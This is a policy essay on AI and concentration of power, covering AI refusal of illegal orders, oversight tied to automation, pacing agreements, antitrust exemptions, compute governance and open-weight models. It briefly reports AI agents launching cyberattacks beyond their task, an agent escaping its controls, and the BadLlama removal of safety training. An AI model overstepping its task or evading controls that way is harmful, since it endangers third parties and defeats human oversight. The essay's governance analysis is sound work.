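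An AI is safer when it refuses to take part in an abuse of power than when it intervenes to stop one. An AI that refuses to arrest a journalist leaves the decision with people, whereas one that locks the police out of their computers has taken power itself. Anthropic's absolute rules follow this principle, because they restrict what Claude does without requiring it to prevent others from doing the same thing.

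The appeals court's ruling creates a problem for this approach. If built-in restrictions can justify excluding a supplier, officials could exclude an AI system because it might refuse an illegal order. Developers would then have a commercial reason to sell more obedient systems. Legislators could prevent this by requiring every system used for policing or military force to be able to refuse illegal orders.

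### An order that a court later strikes down

Some illegal orders look lawful when officials receive them. President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology concerned purchasing, where the executive has broad authority. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. Six months later, Judge Lin held that the order had violated the Constitution.

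An AI agent managing software at one of these agencies would have obeyed if it refused only obviously illegal orders. If it refused every order it thought a court would probably reject, it would be acting as a judge without hearing both sides. It also could hardly have been sure what a court would decide, since judges reached opposite conclusions on two closely related designations.

A better rule would also consider how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the chance that the order is illegal, H the harm of obeying an illegal order and D the cost of delaying a lawful one. The agent should pause and ask for review if

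p × H > (1 − p) × D, or p > D ÷ (D + H).

For the software order, suppose obeying an illegal order does 2 units of harm, because the agency can restore access later, and delaying a legal one does 1. The agent should pause only if it thinks the order is more than 33% likely to be illegal. Otherwise it should obey, record its doubts and make the change easy to reverse. For an order to arrest opposition lawmakers, the harms might be 1,000 units and 10. The agent should then pause and wait for a judge if it thinks the order is more than about 1% likely to be illegal.

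A plotter could manipulate this calculation by inventing an emergency or forging a judge's approval. The law should therefore list the most serious actions and require a judge's approval for them, whatever the agent believes. The agent would also need a direct, secure way to confirm that approval with the court.

Once a court has ruled, the agent should obey the ruling, but doing so may take some care. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that after Lin's decision, Michael insisted Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk. The designation under the other law was still in force, though his statement could look like defiance. An agent would have to know which designation an order relied on, and should ask a human lawyer if it couldn't tell.

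### Oversight that rises with automation

Oversight could become stricter as AI takes over more of a coercive function, such as policing, detention or military force. The number of people an agency still needs to carry out its most serious action is a better indicator of this shift than the share of tasks that AI performs. An army might automate 90% of its paperwork and still need thousands of soldiers to fight, while a police force might automate only its riot squad and no longer need officers to suppress a protest.

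The illustrative ladder below uses that number. No government has adopted it. The middle column assumes, as before, that each person has an independent 2% chance of refusing.

| People still needed | Chance that at least one refuses | New duty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 87% or more | Complete records of instructions to AI |
| 50–99 | 64–86% | A yearly audit by the legislature's own office |
| 20–49 | 33–63% | At least two independent AI suppliers, and outside tests with unlawful orders |
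| 5–19 | 10–32% | A judge's approval for each grave action |
| Fewer than 5 | 8% or less | No such action without a specific law, renewed every year |

Each step keeps the earlier duties. Suppose an agency needs 200 officers to raid a political party's offices across the country. If drones reduce that to 40, the agency must use two suppliers and pass outside tests. If better drones reduce it to ten, a judge must approve every raid. The ladder would also need higher thresholds for leaving a step than for entering it, so that an agency couldn't escape a step by adding one officer just before a raid. For instance, the judge's approval might be required until the number rises to 25.

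Agencies could also cheat by keeping people who merely click "approve". The count should include only people who understand the action, have time to object and can stop it. Inspectors could test this with unannounced drills that include a plainly illegal order. If nobody stopped it, those people shouldn't count, and the agency would move up a step.

The duties should begin when an agency signs a contract for new systems, because a whole unit of robots could arrive at once. For secret programmes, a legislative committee could check the numbers in closed session. The thresholds would also need to vary by function, because a village police station may never have had 100 officers but can't take over a country.

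### Should governments take over AI development?

Nationalisation would go further than giving the public a stake in AI firms, because the government would run AI development itself. Supporters could argue that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. A state may also be better at protecting models from foreign spies, and a single national project could slow down for safety without losing customers to a domestic competitor.

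But a centralised government AI project would also combine the most capable AI with the state's armed forces, police and courts. During its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was able to refuse a demand, publish its reasons and sue, whereas a minister could quickly replace the head of a government laboratory who refused. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to protect any such project against coups.

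Nationalisation is easiest to defend if one company is already so far ahead that no other company or public body can restrain it. AI power would then be concentrated anyway, and a government with independent courts and regular elections might be a safer owner. If the government ignored court rulings, a takeover would probably make things worse. Legislators should set the conditions for a takeover in advance, because the officials who propose one will gain power from it. Legislators could require a two-thirds vote, divide the work among several laboratories with separate leaders, and give courts and the legislature access to the same models.

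Governments could get much of the safety benefit of owning AI developers from milder powers, such as inspecting laboratories, setting security standards and stopping dangerous training runs. If these powers fail, a government can still take ownership later. Undoing government ownership would be harder, because selling a laboratory to private owners wouldn't ensure that officials had deleted every copy of its models.

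## Do AI safety rules concentrate power?

Inspecting laboratories and stopping dangerous training runs would leave AI companies in private hands, but even these milder measures can concentrate power. Licensing that keeps out reckless developers also keeps out careful ones that can't afford a licence. Some people who fear AI accidents and misuse would accept fewer developers in exchange for safety. Others expect safety rules mainly to protect the companies that help write them.

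### The case for fewer developers

The argument for keeping advanced AI in few hands has four premises:

1. Some AI models could let one careless or malicious person cause enormous harm.
2. The more organisations control such models, the more likely it is that one of them will misuse a model or lose control of it.
3. A government can supervise five developers more closely than fifty.
4. Developers in close competition skip safety work that costs them time.

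If all four hold, proliferation (the spread of dangerous models to more people) makes a disaster more likely. Suppose each developer has an independent 1% chance of causing one in a given year. With n developers, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 5% with five developers and 40% with fifty. By contrast, a coup becomes harder when it needs more people.

The fourth premise describes a race. Suppose two labs can each test a new model for three months or release it immediately. If both test, each earns $50 billion. If only one tests, it earns $20 billion and its rival earns $70 billion. If neither tests, each earns $40 billion. Each lab earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both test than if neither does, so an agreement to test would help the labs as well as the public.

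The third premise looks weaker after the summer of 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Similar but less severe incidents happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic. So having few developers hasn't been enough to prevent dangerous incidents. But the largest labs also have the most capable models, and fifty labs with the same models might have done worse.

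### The case that safety rules protect the leaders

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Licences, audits and tests cost a small developer a larger share of its budget.
2. A start-up with no other income can't wait for approval as long as a company that is already selling models.
3. Labs that may discuss how fast to develop AI can also agree to compete less.
4. Regulators rely on the leading companies for expertise, so those companies can shape the rules to suit themselves. This is known as regulatory capture.

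An example can test the first premise. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it adds 0.04% to OpenAI's expected $50 billion compute bill for 2026. It would add 1% to the costs of a developer that spends $2 billion and 20% for one that spends $100 million. But the smallest of the three couldn't afford to train a frontier model anyway. The cost of compute probably keeps far more companies out of the frontier than the cost of compliance does.

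### Do compliance costs raise concentration elsewhere?

Some of the best evidence comes from the GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied their technology. A week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall effect disappeared by the end of 2018 but lasted in advertising, which regulators examined most closely.

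GDPR also seems to have discouraged new products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google Play and halved the number of new ones. App developers are a poor comparison for frontier labs, but a better one for small companies that build products on other companies' models.

Compliance costs may fall most heavily on medium-sized businesses. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022) measured the share of their wage bill that American workplaces spent on complying with regulations. The share was highest at workplaces with about 500 employees and lower at both smaller and larger ones. If AI rules followed this pattern, they would most burden developers that are too large for an exemption but much smaller than OpenAI. These developers are also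 the most likely to challenge the leaders.

These studies support the claim that compliance costs can raise concentration, especially when a law gives small firms little relief. They don't show that the effect is always large or permanent.

### The dispute over pacing

In his September essay, Amodei proposed slowing AI development in three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

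*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

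Whether the waiting period would protect the leaders depends on which developers it applies to. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models in early December. If only the leaders had to wait 60 to 90 days, and Moonshot kept up its old pace, its lag would fall to between 3 and 33 days. If every developer had to wait at the same level of capability, the lag would stay at 93 days but matter less, because progress would be slower.

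A speed limit on AI development doesn't by itself lock in the leaders' advantage, and one that binds only the leaders would reduce it. The leaders will therefore want any limit to cover their rivals too. People who sincerely fear a race would want the same thing, so it's impossible to tell from this demand whether the motive is safety or profit.

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already in Congress, and thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent dangerous releases. If that is right, Anthropic was promoting lighter duties for itself rather than heavier ones that only the leading companies could afford.

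### Which antitrust exemption did the companies want?

There were several requests, and they differed in scope.

- In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill with a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.
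- Amodei's September essay asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.
- Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much wider request. AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

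OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible harm to paying subscribers. The plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements and don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Congress had not enacted an exemption by then.

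Courts have good reason to be wary of such agreements. The two labs in the earlier example face the same incentives as two shops that would both profit from high prices but are each tempted to undercut the other. An agreement helps the participants in either case, but a price agreement hurts customers, while a safety agreement may benefit them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would endanger public safety.

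FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, was most suspicious of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He warned that the regulation would create "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The combination is worse than either part. If leaders agreed to slow down but newcomers could enter freely, the newcomers would overtake them. Regulation alone might keep newcomers out, but customers would still benefit from competition among the leaders.

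In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion seems well founded for a broad exemption, which could cover an agreement to delay better products, but less convincing for a narrow one. For example, if one lab discovers how an agent escaped its controls, telling the other labs that day does little to reduce competition.

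A broad exemption also looks unnecessary if a law limits the pace, because companies that obey the same limit don't need to agree on one. Relatedly, the plaintiffs note that no agency had required the companies to slow down.

The experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly preferred guidance to an antitrust exemption. The Justice Department, for instance, can say in a business review letter whether it would challenge a plan. The Chamber is a business lobby and kept its experts anonymous, but they didn't simply favour its members. One warned of industries that had set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

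### Three bills in Congress

Congress is considering three main proposals for frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The last two columns below are inferences from these provisions.

| Proposal | Main powers | Smaller developers | Government power |
|---|---|---|---|
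| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations check models; no binding federal safety standards | Probably the lightest burden | Smallest increase |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations check models; developers need approval before releasing an advanced one | Delay could ruin a challenger that needs revenue from its first frontier model | Officials could hold back a company by withholding approval |
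| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies; officials set safety standards and can limit the pace of development | Liability for harm is harder for small firms to bear, but limits on the leaders could help followers | Largest increase |

FRONTIER is the closest of the three to a progressive measure. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original July version tiered duties by the developer's size. That would help small companies, though a dangerous model from a small developer might get less scrutiny.

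MONITOR may add less to government power than it first appears to, since it would, according to Hashim and colleagues, in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Unlike informal pressure, a law could also set deadlines for officials and let developers appeal to a court. Without a deadline, a regulator could hold a company back by delaying its decision instead of formally refusing.

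The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or the inputs it puts into developing frontier models. Those inputs could presumably include compute, so the regulator might be able to slow the largest developer's growth for safety reasons and reduce concentration at the same time. But after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials could plausibly set a tighter limit for a company they dislike. A formula that applies equally to every developer above a given size would make this harder.

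Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately. If the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in those 18 months.

### Who controls the chips?

Governments can use compute for safety policy as well as for measuring power. They can monitor who buys AI chips or stop a company from using them for a dangerous training run. Because few companies make the best chips, whoever controls how those chips are used has power over every developer.

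Sastry, Heim and colleagues warned about this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They favour some forms of compute governance, but warn that crude versions could threaten privacy, harm the economy and centralise power. They proposed five safeguards:

- leave small amounts of compute, and computing unrelated to AI, out of the rules;
- use monitoring methods that protect privacy;
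- control compute only for dangers that justify acting in advance;
- regularly review which technologies the rules cover;
- attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control.

The first safeguard would spare universities and most start-ups. The fourth would help keep old limits from covering more ordinary users as powerful chips become common. Neither would stop officials from abusing their control over the largest developers, so the last safeguard seems the most important for limiting the concentration of power. It could include a legal limit on what officials may demand, a requirement that they publish their reasons, and a quick appeal to a court.

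The paper also discusses multiparty control, which would require several parties to consent before a risky training run could go ahead. For example, a company and a regulator might each hold a digital key, with both keys needed to start the run. Either could then block it, so the law would also need a way to resolve deadlocks.

### Rules that ease the conflict

A simple model shows why better safeguards can matter more than the number of developers. Suppose the expected harm from accidents and misuse is a units per developer, and the harm from concentrated power is b units divided by the number of developers, n. Total harm is

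L(n) = an + b/n,

which is lowest when n = √(b/a). If a is 1 and b is 100, the best number is ten, and total harm is 20 units. Two developers would bring 52 units, and so would fifty. If safety rules cut the harm per developer to a quarter of a unit, the best number doubles to 20 and total harm falls to 10. Nobody knows the real values of a and b, and harm may not follow this pattern. But the model suggests that a safety rule can support dispersal if it makes each developer safer without driving many away.

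Applying the heaviest duties only above a certain size would spare most companies from them. Governments could also pay for smaller developers' tests or let them use a public testing laboratory. Small developers' models would still need a basic check for the most dangerous abilities.

The US already has a useful precedent for cooperation between labs. Under the Defense Production Act, companies can make voluntary agreements for national defence and gain protection from antitrust claims. Before an agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. Government officials supervise the meetings and companies keep records. Agreements expire after five years unless the government renews them. In 2020 the emergency agency FEMA used this power to coordinate medical supplies for the pandemic response.

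Five years would be far too long for AI, but Congress could adapt the idea. In this illustrative version, how freely labs may talk depends on how much the subject affects competition:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Security threats and accidents | Labs may share information at once, and must keep a record |
| Safety tests and standards | A government observer attends, and publishes minutes within 30 days |
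| The pace of training or release | Labs may discuss only how to carry out a limit set by the safety authority, which expires after six months |
| Prices, customers, pay and chip purchases | No protection from antitrust law |

The published minutes could leave out dangerous technical details, as long as the competition authority received the full record. Smaller developers should be able to attend meetings on standards, since they might otherwise learn about a costly new test only after the leading developers had designed it around their own systems. The six-month expiry date would force officials to justify each limit again. But a necessary limit could lapse during a political deadlock, so the law might allow one short emergency extension.

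Two separate authorities should supervise safety limits. A safety authority would decide whether a danger justifies a limit, and a competition authority would check whether a less restrictive one would work. One of the Chamber's experts argued that competition agencies have neither the mandate nor the expertise to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. A safety agency, however, might come to prefer a few familiar companies because they are easier to supervise. If the two authorities disagreed, a court could decide quickly, and the limit would apply in the meantime only if the danger was urgent.

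### Open models with dangerous abilities

These designs work less well for open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this for copies that people run themselves.

Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues reversed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start is more promising. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them that knowledge, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

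If existing tools already pose a danger, that danger is a weak reason to block a model's release. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues recommend assessing how much risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models and other technology, such as search engines. A model that only repeats public textbooks would add little risk, while one that could guide a novice past the practical difficulties of making a pathogen could add a great deal.

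The value of a delay also depends on the kind of danger. Open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, so defenders with early access to a closed model have time to fix many software flaws before attackers get an open model of similar ability. Defenders have fewer quick fixes for a biological weapon, because new vaccines and treatments must be produced and distributed as well as designed. Delaying publication by six months may therefore be enough for some cyber capabilities but do little about biological ones.

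American licensing can't solve this alone, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The US could block the next version of Amazon's Ergo while people everywhere kept downloading Moonshot's models. That would weaken an American alternative to closed models without removing the danger. Amodei's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, might eventually cover such releases, though Amodei acknowledges that verifying compliance would be hard.

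If governments blocked all such releases, a few closed developers would be the only suppliers of some very valuable abilities. Regulators could soften this by giving approved universities and rival companies supervised access at a regulated price. They could also require developers to publish a version without the dangerous ability where that is technically possible. But people would still need someone's permission to use the full model.

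For a model that could help many people cause mass deaths, the concentration of power that licensing causes is probably a smaller danger than open release, because a later government can loosen a licence but nobody can recall published weights. For most open models, concentration is the larger danger, because their misuse is less severe and they limit what the leading developers can charge. A sensible law would therefore allow publication by default and require the government to show, with independent tests, that a particular release would be exceptionally dangerous before restricting it.
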